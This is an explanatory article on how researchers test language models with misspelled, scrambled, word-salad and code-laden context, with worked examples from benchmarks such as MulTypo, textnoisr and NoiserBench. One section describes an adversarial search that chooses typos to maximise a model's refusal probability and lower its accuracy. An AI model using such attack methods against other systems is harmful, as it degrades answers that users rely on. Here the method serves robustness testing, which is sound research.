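# Testing language models on garbled, misspelled and code-containing text in their context

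## What garbled context is and how a model reads it

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Its context is all the text it has before it answers: the instructions, any documents, the earlier conversation and the question. In everyday use, that text often contains misspellings, scanning errors, strings of meaningless words, web addresses and fragments of program code. Researchers study the effect of this noise by giving a model the same question with and without it and comparing the answers.

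The table shows a document that answers the question "How long is the base of the Great Pyramid of Giza?" The clean sentence comes from an example that Wu, Zhang and colleagues give to a model in *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024). The other rows add invented noise.

| Version | Text in the context |
|---|---|
| Clean | The base of the Great Pyramid of Giza is 756 feet long. |
| With typos | The bsae of the Graet Pyramid of Giza is 756 feet lnog. |
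| With a line of word salad | The base of the Great Pyramid of Giza is 756 feet long. Copper willing fence orbit under lately march. |
| With a URL and a code fragment | The base of the Great Pyramid `example.org/giza?id=417` of Giza is 756 feet long. `for i in range(3): print(i)` |

A person can find the answer, 756 feet, in every row. The typos change the sentence that contains the answer, while the word salad is only added after that sentence.

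### How documents reach the model

A document like this one often enters the context through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system stores passages of text. For each question, a search component called the retriever ranks the passages by how well they match it, and the system pastes the best few into the context next to the question. The model can then answer from material that wasn't in its training data, such as recent news or a company's private files. But if the retriever picks irrelevant or incorrect passages, they can make the answers worse, as *The Powerless Noise* (2026) points out.

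The golden document is the one that contains the correct answer. Testers commonly put it in the context themselves, so that a failed search can't be the cause of a wrong answer. On seven sets of questions, Wu and colleagues found that the model Llama3-8B-Instruct averaged 51.58% correct with no documents and 86.57% with the golden document alone. The 35-point gap is a rough estimate of how much accuracy that model could lose if noise made the document unreadable.

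Some tests use base models, which are trained only to continue text. Others use instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. Testers have to question the two kinds differently. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) gave their base models an unfinished sentence such as "The capital of France is" and checked which of several endings got the highest probability, after adjusting for length. An instruction-tuned model usually writes a reply, and the tester then has to extract the answer from it. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine base models and the instruction-tuned version of each, so that they could compare the two kinds directly.

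### Where the noise comes from

Typos come from slips, fast typing and unfamiliar keyboards, so they turn up most obviously in what the user types. Paper documents can pick up similar errors when they are scanned, because optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns a picture of a page into text, confuses characters that look alike, such as the letter O and the digit 0. A bad scan of the pyramid sentence might read "7S6 feet 1ong". Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *OCR Hinders RAG* that RAG systems often draw on scanned PDFs and that even the leading OCR programs make mistakes on some kinds of page. These mistakes stay in the document store and are retrieved along with any passage that contains them.

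Web pages add a different kind of clutter. An extractor is a program that tries to keep a page's main text and drop the rest, but it can leave in unwanted material or damage the text it should keep. *ReScraper* (2026) lists navigation menus, cookie notices, share buttons, tag clouds, comment forms and text from hidden parts of the page as unwanted material. A tag cloud flattened into a single line is probably the closest thing to word salad that an ordinary website produces. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) compares extractors on programming pages, where jusText deletes blocks of code and trafilatura collapses their spacing. A collapsed example may no longer work in a language such as Python, where indentation is part of the grammar.

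Another source is agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and call other programs, or tools, along the way. The output of those tools goes into the agent's context. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, describe a coding agent that may read long source files, execution logs and tool results before making one small edit. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) studies agents that operate a geochemistry simulator whose reports can be as long as 846,800 characters. The software around the agent can cut such a report to a fixed length and paste it into the context, or save it to a file for the agent to search. The report is orderly by its own rules and counts as noise only because most of it is irrelevant to the question.

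### How a typo changes the tokens

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and gives each token a number. The model uses the number to look up a list of values, called a vector, and all its later computation starts from these vectors rather than from letters. Two spellings that look almost the same to a person can therefore reach the model as quite different numbers.

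The tokenizer takes its tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which its makers build from a large sample of text. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes, joins the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in the sample into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent words end up as one token, while rare words stay in pieces. The fourteen tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compare have vocabularies ranging from 259 entries to more than 256,000.

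Now consider the word "doctor" with its last two letters swapped. These are some of the cuts they report:

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct + ro |
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do + ct + ro |
| mBERT | doctor | doc + tro |
| Comma | do + ctor | doc + tro |
| ByT5 | d + o + c + t + o + r | d + o + c + t + r + o |

In the GPT-4o, Llama-3.2 and mBERT rows, swapping two letters splits the token for "doctor" into two or three fragments, so its number no longer appears in the input. The joins that would form the whole word don't happen because they need its letters in the right order. Only ByT5, which works on single bytes, keeps the same tokens, though in a different order.

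The fragments can be very rare. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", which is normally one token but becomes "ass" and "sembly" when someone types a third s. Byte-pair encoding creates pieces like "sembly" while building tokens for longer words, and keeps them in the vocabulary. Once the whole word has its own token, the piece seldom appears by itself in training text, so the model has little chance to learn how to handle it. Other fragments are common but unrelated to the meaning of the original word. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg", and "you" has nothing to do with age.

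A model also can't rely on a word's pieces adding up to the whole word, even when the spelling is correct. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.21 for "assignment" split into "assign" and "ment", on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Some typos leave a word as a single token. A tokenizer built from web text that often contains "teh" may well have a token for it, whereas one built from carefully edited text probably will not. Some typos also produce another real word. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a sentence about the number of days in a week, six of their fourteen models got it wrong, even though both words have their own tokens. If a Cyrillic "а" replaces the Latin letter, the word looks the same on screen, but the tokenizer receives a different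 character.

Meaningless letter strings, or pseudo-words, split into especially many tokens for their length. In the tests by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words came to about 21,130 characters, a little over two characters per token including spaces, compared with roughly four for ordinary English. Garbled text can therefore take up about twice as much of the context as normal prose of the same length, so a tester comparing the two has to decide whether to match them by characters or by tokens.

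### Names for the noise

Wu and colleagues built NoiserBench to test RAG with seven types of noise: semantic, datatype, illegal sentence, counterfactual, supportive, orthographic and prior. Three of these types concern garbled text.

Orthographic noise means errors in how words are written, such as misspellings, lengthened words ("looong") and scanning errors. Illegal sentence noise, or word salad, is a run of real words that does not form a grammatical sentence. The example in NoiserBench is "history transform cover managed that hand black". Word salad differs from pseudo-words because its words appear in the model's training data. Datatype noise means a mixture of different kinds of data in one text, such as a Wikipedia article with links throughout. NoiserBench limits the kinds to prose, URLs and code.

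Well-written documents that are false or misleading are a different problem, because the fault is in their claims rather than their form.

### Damaged text and added text

In judging a test, where the noise falls often matters more than what type it is. Noise can damage the words that carry the question or the answer, or it can sit beside them and leave them intact. If deleting whole words or lines of noise restores the original prompt exactly, the noise was only added; otherwise, it damaged the original wording. In the table at the start, the rows with word salad and with the URL and code pass this check, and the row with typos fails it.

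Garbling text often removes less information than one might expect, because written language is redundant. For example, "Graet Pyramid" almost certainly means "Great Pyramid". Numbers and names lack this redundancy. If a typo turns 756 into 765, the sentence still reads smoothly but supports a wrong answer, and a model that follows the document faithfully will give that answer. Zhao and colleagues therefore don't insert typos into numbers. They also leave the task instructions clean, because garbling them might change what the model is supposed to do.

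How much garbled text a model can repair depends on what other information it has. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) reports that agents cope much better with noise in the user's instructions than with noise in the output of their tools. The paper attributes this to the fact that common sense can often fill in what a user meant, whereas a tool result may be the agent's only evidence about the state of the task. This seems plausible, but the benchmark used different kinds of noise for instructions and tool output. The tool noise included outright tool failures, which did the most harm.

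Added text removes nothing, so in principle a model could ignore it. The cleanest version of the test comes from Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, who put a long block of pseudo-words in front of a question and leave the question as it was. Even so, added text can have an effect. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, illustrate this with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". A model gives every possible next token a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. They put different short texts in front of the sentence and recorded how the score of "Berlin" changed:

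- "Germany's capital city is Berlin." raised it by 4.8.
- "Computers are useful." lowered it by 1.1.
- "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." lowered it by 2.3.
- "Calculator." lowered it by 0.2.

The scores are logarithmic. If all the other scores stayed the same, a fall of 1.1 would cut the odds of "Berlin" against any other word to about a third of their previous value, and a fall of 2.3 would cut them to about a tenth. "Berlin" may still be the most likely word by a wide margin if it started far enough ahead. The example also suggests that a sensible but irrelevant sentence can interfere more than a stray word, though one query is not enough to establish this.

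Each of the three types of noise can either damage the evidence or leave it intact. Random words do no damage when they follow the evidence, but *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026), a study of models that take in pictures as well as text, uses them to replace the passage's words in steps of 20% until no original words are left, which damages the evidence severely. Typos in a passage unrelated to the question take no evidence away. Datatype noise is harder to classify. A URL in the middle of a sentence leaves every word intact but breaks up the sentence. NoiserBench also has a language model insert its URLs and code, and instructs it to preserve only the key answer information, so the rest of the document may change. Scanned documents can contain both kinds of noise. *OCR Hinders RAG* separates recognition errors, which alter the content,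 from formatting noise such as stray spaces and commands for bold type, which does not.

The distinction also determines what counts as a good score. When text is only added, the context still contains everything the model needs, so the fair comparison is its accuracy in the clean condition, with the same questions and prompt but no noise. Some loss of accuracy may be unavoidable when text is damaged. If "756" can no longer be recovered from the context, a model can produce the number only from memory or by luck. Before blaming the model for a wrong answer, a tester therefore has to show that the damaged text still supported the right one.

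## Generating spelling errors

The usual way to produce misspelled test questions is to start from correct text and let a program add the errors. Most such programs use four operations:

| Operation | What happens | "Pyramid" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | One letter gives way to another | Pyranid |
| Insert | An extra letter appears | Pyramnid |
| Delete | A letter drops out | Pyamid |
| Transpose | Two neighbouring letters change places | Pyrmaid |

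The programs differ in where they put the errors, which letters they use and how they count them. These choices can change the measured loss of accuracy severalfold, even when the number of errors stays the same.

### How MulTypo chooses its typos

The simplest generator picks words, letters and operations at random. When it needs a new letter, it takes any letter of the alphabet, so it turns "feet" into "fqet" as readily as into "fert". A person is more likely to type "fert", because R is next to E on the keyboard. Zhao and colleagues built MulTypo, the generator behind their multilingual tests, to imitate such slips. It works in these steps:

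1. Multiply the number of words by the typo rate and round the result. This gives the number of typos to insert.
2. Draw a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, because longer words attract more typos. A nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely as a four-letter word.
3. If the word has only one character or contains a number, in digits or in words such as "three", draw another.
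4. Draw a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, because people seldom get it wrong. The second has 0.1, the last has 0.2, and the weights rise evenly in between.
5. Draw an operation. Insertion has a probability of 15.25%, and each of the other three has 28.25%.
6. Apply the operation within the limits of the keyboard. A new letter must come from the key immediately to the left or right in the same row. Two letters may change places only if different hands type them, since many swaps happen when the hands get out of step.
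7. If the edit is impossible or would undo an earlier one, try another operation on the same word.
8. Halve the word's weight and go back to step 2, until the text has enough typos or the program reaches its limit on retries.

At a typo rate of 25%, MulTypo has to insert three typos into the twelve-word sentence from the previous section, "The base of the Great Pyramid of Giza is 756 feet long". It does not change 756, and it weights each of the other eleven words by the square root of its length. These weights add up to about 20.6. "Pyramid" has a weight of √7, or 2.6, so its chance of selection is 13%, while each "of" has a chance of 7%.

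Suppose the program draws "Pyramid". The weights of its letters are 0, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.18 and 0.20, so the final d is twice as likely as the y to get the error. If the program picks the m and replaces it, the new letter has to be n, because the key on the other side of M is a comma. The word becomes "Pyranid". The word's weight then halves, so it is slightly less likely than "of" to be drawn next.

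Suppose the program next draws "Great" and tries to swap the e and the a. The left hand types both letters, so the program rejects "Graet" and tries another operation, perhaps a deletion that gives "Grat". Finally, it swaps the n and the g in "long", which is allowed because the right hand types n and the left hand types g. The finished sentence is "The base of the Grat Pyranid of Giza is 756 feet logn."

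The hand rule is probably too strict to match real typing, because people sometimes swap letters typed by the same hand. It would exclude every typo in the first table of the previous section ("bsae", "Graet" and "lnog").

The typo rate in MulTypo is the number of typos divided by the number of words. Because one word can receive several typos, a rate of 70% damages only a little under 60% of the words, according to a rough calculation that assumes words of equal length.

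The published software, cisnlp's *MULTYPO*, also differs from the paper in some details. It can replace a letter with one from the keyboard row above or below, while the paper uses only letters from the same row. In its documentation's example, a 25% setting produces four typos in ten words, where the paper's rule would give two or three. Testers should therefore state which version they used and count the typos in the finished text.

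MulTypo imitates typing on a physical keyboard. It doesn't cover phones, where autocorrect can turn a typo into a wrong but correctly spelled word, or languages such as Chinese and Japanese, whose writers usually type sounds and then pick characters.

### How realistic the typos are

Zhao and colleagues tested whether people found their typos realistic. Each participant read 30 misspelled sentences in one language, half from MulTypo and half from a naive generator that ignores the keyboard, and marked each as natural or unnatural. In English, participants judged an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, against 4.79 of the naive generator's. MulTypo scored significantly higher in eleven of the twelve languages. The exception was Arabic, where it scored 6.00 and the naive generator 6.60.

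The instructions may have biased this result. They defined natural typos as realistic keyboard mistakes and gave errors "influenced by the keyboard layout or adjacent keys" as an example, which is how the two generators differ. For some languages, many participants weren't fluent, including nine of the fifteen for Georgian, who had only a basic command of it. Two-thirds of the sentences had typo rates of 40% or 70%, which participants found less natural whichever generator was used. The study is decent evidence that MulTypo is the more realistic of the two generators, but it didn't compare MulTypo's typos with a record of what people actually type.

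MulTypo's errors also tend to lower models' scores less than naive ones do. Zhao and colleagues compared the two on Qwen3-4B at typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. Naive typos lowered scores significantly more at every rate in reading comprehension and mathematical word problems. The difference was not significant at any rate in two other tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and answering exam questions.

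The gap can be large. At a typo rate of 70%, Gemma-3-4b solved 38.8% of the mathematical problems with MulTypo's errors and only 12.0% with naive ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because models have already seen realistic typos in their training data. This fits with how tokenizers work, since a common misspelling can have its own token. But MulTypo's protection of numbers may also contribute to the gap. The paper describes the naive generator as using the same four operations without the keyboard rules. If that generator also lacked the protection, it could have changed numbers and made some of the problems impossible to solve.

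### Why typo rates are hard to compare

Findings on spelling errors seem to conflict. *Robustness of Large Language Models to Perturbations in Text* (Singh, Singh and Vatsal, 2024) found that generative models are quite robust to artificial noise, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that typos consistently lower accuracy. The two papers tested different models on different tasks, and they may also have corrupted the text to different degrees. Comparing their typo rates can settle this only if both use the same unit.

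MulTypo counts typos per word. Other generators count them per character, including *textnoisr*, a Python package that Wu and colleagues used for the orthographic noise in NoiserBench. If each character has an error with probability p, independently of the others, then a word of L letters has no errors with probability (1 − p)^L and at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^L.

| Error rate per character | Damaged 3-letter words | Damaged 5-letter words | Damaged 10-letter words |
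|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 3% | 9% | 14% | 26% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 16% | 41% | 58% | 83% |

An error rate of 10% per character damages about four times as many five-letter words as a rate of 10% per word. A per-character rate of about 2% damages about 10% of five-letter words.

The formula makes the share of damaged words comparable, but not the number of errors in each damaged word. At 16% per character, a damaged five-letter word contains 1.4 errors on average, while MulTypo at a low rate nearly always puts only one error in a damaged word.

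The character error rate is the number of single-character replacements, insertions and deletions needed to restore the original text, divided by the length of that text, so a swap counts as two errors. The damaged pyramid sentence above has three typos in twelve words, or 25%, but its character error rate is 4 in 55, or about 7%.

Some generators have several settings that a paper might call the typo rate. The character-error tool in nlpaug, another Python package, by default changes 30% of the words and 30% of the characters in each of those words. It also skips words of fewer than four characters and changes at most ten words per text. In a 200-word passage, the ten-word limit lowers the share of damaged words from 30% to 5%, so reporting only "30% noise" would overstate that share by a factor of six.

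### Random letters and real mistakes

The main advantage of textnoisr is precise control over the character error rate. The user sets a target rate, and the measured rate approaches it as the amount of text grows. In Preligens Lab's *Tutorial* for the package, a target of 10% on a collection of film reviews gave a measured rate of 9.8%.

The package applies the four operations one after another, so running each at 10% would produce far too many errors. According to Preligens Lab's *API Reference*, the package instead inverts the formula above, which gives a rate of about 2.6% for each operation. Swaps need a separate correction because they count as two errors and the package never swaps the same character twice in a row.

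textnoisr's errors don't look much like real typos. By default, it draws new letters from the whole alphabet in both upper and lower case, and the tutorial's examples include "smaJl" for "small" and "wouOd" for "would". It also treats spaces like any other character. When it only deleted characters, at a rate of 20%, "duck-billed platypus" became "dckilledplypus". A tester can keep the spaces intact by splitting the text into words before adding the noise.

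textnoisr doesn't protect digits either. At 10% per character, a three-digit number has a 27% chance of damage, so textnoisr will often corrupt a numerical answer in a document. It suits tests that need a precise amount of damage in any kind of text, but it is a poor choice for testing ordinary typing, at least with its default settings.

Another approach is to collect mistakes people have actually made. Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, built WikiTypo from the edit history of Wikipedia. They compared successive versions of articles, and where an editor had replaced a word with one that differed by a single character, they took the old word as the typo and the new one as its correction. After inspecting 320,000 pages, they had 9,370 pairs for English, 15,000 for German and 3,300 for Hindi, plus lists for Spanish,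 French and Turkish. To make a noisy test, they replaced words in the test sentences with misspellings from the lists.

Collecting real typos removes the need to guess what they look like, but the collection method has its own bias. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues used the Levenshtein distance, on which the character error rate is based. Its standard form counts a swap of two adjacent letters as two edits, so a filter that accepts only a distance of one will miss "teh" for "the". The filter also doesn't separate corrections from changes of meaning. Zhao and colleagues note that WikiTypo contains some words that editors replaced with words of a different meaning.

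Words that aren't in the list also stay unchanged. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues aimed to change up to 20% of each sentence, with a limit of four words, but in the sentence-pair task they changed from 9% of the words in Hindi to 15% in Turkish. The list had so few misspelled names that they used nlpaug's keyboard errors for a name-recognition task.

They trained nine models of 0.2 to 13 billion parameters on three tasks and compared their scores on clean and noisy text. The average drop across all tasks and languages ranged from 2.3 percentage points for the largest mT5 model to 4.3 for BLOOM-7B. The drop depended more on the task than on the model. Scores fell by about five points for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but by less than one point for recognising what a user wants from a short request. The sentence pairs are longer, so each contained more errors.

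Performance on the sentence-pair task dropped most in English. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues attribute this partly to the amount of noise, which affected 14% of English words. The amount of noise can't be the whole explanation, because Turkish had slightly more noise but a smaller drop in every model that they tested on both languages.

When Zhao and colleagues also put WikiTypo's real errors into their tests at a rate of 70%, Gemma-3-4b scored lower in all five tasks than it did with MulTypo's simulated errors. In mathematics, it solved 16.4% of the problems, against 38.8% with MulTypo. The words with changed meanings may explain some of the difference. Even so, it is risky to assume that errors from a realistic-looking generator do as much harm as real ones.

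### Scrambling whole words

Scrambling shuffles all the letters of a word except the first and last. People can often read text like this, an effect known as typoglycemia. A tester can describe the method in one line and apply it to any share of the words. It damages long words far more than a single typo does, but leaves words of up to three letters unchanged.

Scrambling a word's inner letters can turn it into another word, such as "form" into "from". Sperduti (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, argues that relatively few English words have this problem and that the ones that do usually appear in very different contexts. He trained versions of BERT, an older and smaller language model, on clean and on scrambled Wikipedia text, and found that scrambling reduced performance less than expected. Training on scrambled text gives a model a chance to adapt, so testers can't infer from this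 result how a model trained on normal text would do. *Word Form Matters* (2025) cites earlier studies in which GPT-4 and other advanced models accurately rebuilt heavily scrambled words.

Scrambling the letters within words tests how much disorder a model can tolerate. It doesn't simulate typing, because people rarely shuffle five letters in the middle of a word by accident. Numbers again need to be excluded, because scrambling can turn 1945 into 1495.

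### Searching for the most harmful typo

An adversarial search looks for the typos that most damage the model's answers, whereas the methods so far place errors without regard to those answers. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used such a search in *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* to build R2ATA, a set of test questions.

The search first measures how strongly each word in a question affects the probability that the model will reply, "Sorry, I'm unable to answer the question." It then makes a batch of copies of the question, each with a single random typo in one of the most influential words. The possible typos are a neighbouring key, a doubled letter, a missing letter and an extra space. The search keeps the copy that makes the refusal most likely and repeats the process until it has made the required number of edits. The objective is to minimise the loss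 −log p(T | Q), where T is the refusal and Q is the misspelled question.

Gan and colleagues also tested typos made at random. Four random typos lowered the accuracy of Mistral-7B by an average of 2.6 percentage points over three sets of reasoning questions, while four typos from the search lowered it by 11.9. Both methods use the same kinds of mistake, so most of the difference comes from choosing the place and the letter.

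Some of the edits chosen by the search also change a word's apparent meaning. In a question about what an objective should not be, the search turned "objective" into "object ve", which begins with a different English word. A person would probably notice and correct this, but it shows how the search finds rare typos that a hurried typist would make only by bad luck.

The search needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide. Gan and colleagues therefore tested GPT-4 on questions with typos they had found by searching against Mistral-7B. On a sample of 100 school mathematics questions, eight edits lowered GPT-4's score from 88% to 81%. A search against GPT-4 itself might have lowered it further.

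An adversarial result is the right evidence when someone may deliberately misspell text to make a model fail, but it is weak evidence of how ordinary users' typos affect the model. Reporting the 11.9-point loss as the effect of any four typos would overstate the effect of random ones more than fourfold.

### What a tester has to report

A reader can't interpret a typo rate without knowing where the errors were placed. Gan and colleagues compared errors in the question with errors in the instructions, which they made with a different tool. On the two sets of questions that had instructions, four random typos in the question lowered Mistral-7B's score by 1.7 points on average, while the errors in the instructions lowered it by 0.1. In RAG tests, it also matters when the errors are added. Errors added to the stored documents before the search may keep the retriever from finding those documents,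 while errors added to the golden document after it is placed in the context affect only the model.

"Typos in the question" can mean several things. Zhao and colleagues also misspell the worked examples before each question, apart from the correct answers. Gan and colleagues leave such examples clean because they assume that users copy them. In multiple-choice tests, both groups put errors into the answer options as well as the question. A report should say which parts the generator could change and which it had to leave unchanged, such as numbers, names or the words that contain the answer.

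An error rate needs a unit, such as typos per word, errors per character or edits per question. A fixed number of edits produces a higher rate in shorter questions, since four typos affect up to 40% of the words in a ten-word question but at most 4% in a hundred-word question. The rate measured in the finished text is more informative than the rate set beforehand, because limits, protected words and gaps in a typo list can make the two differ.

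Finally, the tester should report the random seed, the number that fixes the generator's random choices. The same version of the generator makes the same errors when given the same seed. textnoisr sets no seed by default, so two runs will normally produce different text. The tester should give every model the same misspelled questions and repeat the test with several seeds, since a single typo can change an answer. Publishing the misspelled questions is safer than reporting only the seed, because a later version of the generator may make different choices from the same seed.

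## Generating word salad and inserting URLs and code

A typo generator alters words already in the text, but testing word salad, URLs or code requires adding new material to the context, which may accidentally contain the answer or a hint of it. If a language model inserts the material, it may also rewrite the evidence.

### Recipes for meaningless text

The simplest way to make word salad is to draw words at random from a list and write them one after another. Wu and colleagues did this for NoiserBench, using a language model's vocabulary as the list. Such a vocabulary also contains word fragments, digits and punctuation marks, so a tester who wants only whole words has to filter it or use an ordinary word list.

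Pseudo-words take a few more steps. Zhang and colleagues make them as follows:

1. Generate random strings of three to eight lowercase letters.
2. Remove every string whose frequency in English is above a threshold, to get rid of real words.
3. Keep the remaining strings as a fixed vocabulary.
4. For each context, draw strings from this vocabulary with equal probability and join them with spaces until the text is long enough.

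The filter matters most for short strings. There are only 17,576 three-letter strings, and many are words, names or abbreviations, such as "cat", "leo" and "dna". Almost none of the more than 200 billion eight-letter strings mean anything. A frequency threshold will still let very rare words through.

Zhang and colleagues prepared ten contexts made of pseudo-words and sent each one as a separate message between the developer's instructions and the question. They chose pseudo-words because the result looks like text but contains almost nothing a model could recognise. They accept that these contexts don't resemble natural ones, and they also tried random web pages and earlier questions and answers for comparison.

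Another of their alternatives was to draw random tokens from a tokenizer's vocabulary, which gives a jumble of word fragments, numbers, punctuation and bits of code. The tester has to leave out control tokens, such as the marker that ends the user's turn, because they would change the structure of the prompt. Converting the tokens to text and back can also change how many there are, since neighbouring fragments may join into longer tokens.

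In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) inserted a long run of slashes between the instructions and the question.

| Recipe | Example | Possible overlap with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | copper willing fence orbit | Any word on the list |
| Pseudo-words | vokte rzim qualpf | Hardly any whole words, but some tokens |
| Random tokens | ing 417 }; Paris _id | Words, numbers and option letters |
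| One repeated symbol | ////////// | None, unless the answer contains the symbol |

### Chance overlap with the answer

Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which models gave a higher probability to tokens that had already appeared in the context, whether or not they were relevant. Noise that includes a word from one of the options in a multiple-choice question could therefore pull the model towards that option and distort the test, even if the noise contains no statement about the question.

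The risk that the noise contains the answer word by chance grows with the length of the noise. If a program draws n words with equal probability from a list of V words, a particular word on the list appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 1/V)^n. With a list of 30,000 words, the answer word appears in 0.3% of 100-word lines and 15% of 5,000-word contexts. If the tester prepares ten 5,000-word contexts for each question, the chance that at least one contains the word is 81%.

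These figures are based on every word being equally likely. If the program draws words according to how often people use them, answers such as "two" or "London" will turn up far more often. The program can easily prevent this by removing every word that appears in the question, the correct answer or the other options before drawing.

Pseudo-words avoid most of this trouble because they contain only lowercase letters, so they can't include a numerical answer or the capital letter of an option. Their tokens can still overlap with those of the answer, though. For example, the tokenizer may split "vcatrp" into pieces, one of which is "cat". If a test requires no overlap at all, the tester should compare the tokens of the noise and the answer as well as their words.

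### Asking a language model to degrade a text

A tester can also ask a language model to make a clean text worse. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* to test safety filters for agents that search the web and write reports. They had the model o4-mini add typos, stock phrases, repetition or vague wording to harmless research requests without changing the intent. For another category of faulty input, the model produced data files with missing field names, mixed character encodings or unbalanced brackets.

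This method is quick, and its mixture of faults probably looks more like careless human writing than random words do. But the tester doesn't control how many errors the model makes or where it puts them. The instruction also contains a conflict, since vague wording can change what a request means. That is tolerable when a filter only has to recognise a poor request, but in a test of accuracy, the question might no longer have one right answer.

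Publishing the degraded texts matters even more here than with a typo generator, because the model behind a commercial service can change.

### Inserting URLs and code

Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT insert the URLs and code in NoiserBench. They told it to preserve the key answer information and gave it some examples, the question with its answer, and the document that supports the answer.

A model is good at choosing material that fits the subject, such as a plausible link for an article about Egypt. The danger is that it produces a new version of the document instead of adding to the old one. Here are some invented results for the pyramid sentence from the first section:

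| Result | Text after the edit |
|---|---|
| Intended | The base of the Great Pyramid of Giza (`example.org/giza`) is 756 feet long. |
| Evidence lost | The Great Pyramid of Giza (`example.org/giza`) has a very long base. |
| Answer reworded | The base of the Great Pyramid of Giza (`example.org/giza`) is 252 yards long. |
| Answer repeated | `base_ft = 756` The base of the Great Pyramid of Giza is 756 feet long. |

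The repeated answer is easy to overlook because the text still contains the evidence. ChatGPT is given both the question and the answer, so its version may state the relevant fact more plainly or more often than the original did. Better evidence could then raise the score even if the URLs and code had no effect.

*Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two checks for edits made by a model. The researchers tested changes that should not alter a document's meaning, such as a simpler style or a different file format.

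Yang and colleagues first use a language model to check whether the original and edited documents entail each other, meaning that each follows from the other. They keep the pair only if the model answers yes in both directions. The second check searches both documents for the correct answer as a string of characters. They discard the edited version if the answer appears in only one of them.

Each check catches errors that the other misses. An entailment model might accept "252 yards" in place of "756 feet", but the string search would reject it. The string search would accept an edit that applies "756 feet" to a different pyramid, which the entailment check should reject. Neither will reliably detect a duplicated answer, so a tester should also count how often the answer occurs before and after the edit.

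The two-way entailment check needs an adjustment for URLs and code. A code fragment may contain information that doesn't follow from the original document, so a strict judge would reject even a perfect insertion. The tester can strip out the URLs and code before comparing the remaining text with the original.

Yang and colleagues started with 100,000 pairs of questions and documents. In their final dataset, they kept 79,203 pairs for style changes and 84,013 for paraphrases, both written by a language model, and 98,714 for format changes, which a program made by putting each document into a fixed template. Inserting a link alters much less text than changing the style, so fewer edits should fail, but these numbers are a good reason to check the edited documents.

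Templates are safer where they suit the test. A program copies the document unchanged into a template in HTML, the code behind web pages, or another format such as JSON. Yang and colleagues made up Wikipedia and Twitter addresses and placed them in the HTML. A tester can get some of a model's variety without risking changes to the document by asking the model only for URLs and code fragments and having a program insert them between sentences. Deleting the insertions should restore the original document exactly.

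Code can lower accuracy even when the wording is intact. On questions that the model could answer without documents, wrapping the golden document in HTML lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 70.81% to 65.18% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 63.91% to 55.75%. Markdown, which adds only a # before the title, made almost no difference to Mistral-7B and raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by about 3 points. The effect of datatype noise therefore varies with the kind of code.

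### How Wu and colleagues built NoiserBench

NoiserBench is a useful worked example because it tests word salad, datatype noise and spelling errors on the same questions, and because Wu and colleagues called two of the three beneficial based on the results. They built the benchmark in four steps.

**Collecting questions.** The 26,855 candidate questions and their answers came from seven existing datasets. Some need a single fact, as in Natural Questions (NQ) and RGB, a set based on recent news. Others require the model to combine facts, as in HotpotQA, 2WikiMQA, Bamboogle, StrategyQA and TempQA. ChatGPT removed ambiguous questions, and people reviewed the rest. The paper gives a maximum of 500 test questions per dataset. An eighth set, PriorQA, contains questions with a false premise, such as which country hosted the 1980 FIFA World Cup, which never took place.

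Wu and colleagues used an entailment model, bart-large-mnli, to estimate the probability that each answer follows from its document, and kept only examples with a probability of at least 0.8. They applied this filter before adding noise, so it can't remove examples whose evidence ChatGPT later loses while inserting URLs and code.

Besides the word salad and the datatype noise, the researchers used textnoisr to add spelling errors at a default rate of 0.3. If this is a rate per character, it damages about 83% of five-letter words. They searched Wikipedia for unrelated documents and for documents on the right topic that lacked the answer. To create false documents, they took wrong answers from Google results and had ChatGPT write up to 50 words of realistic evidence for each.

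Each question was converted to multiple choice so that a program could mark it. The options were usually the correct answer, two false answers and "Uncertain", in random order. The model saw no worked examples.

In the five-document context that the paper analyses, the golden document has two noise documents before it and two after. The baseline contains only the golden document, so adding noise also makes the context longer and increases the number of documents. These differences affect how to read the results.

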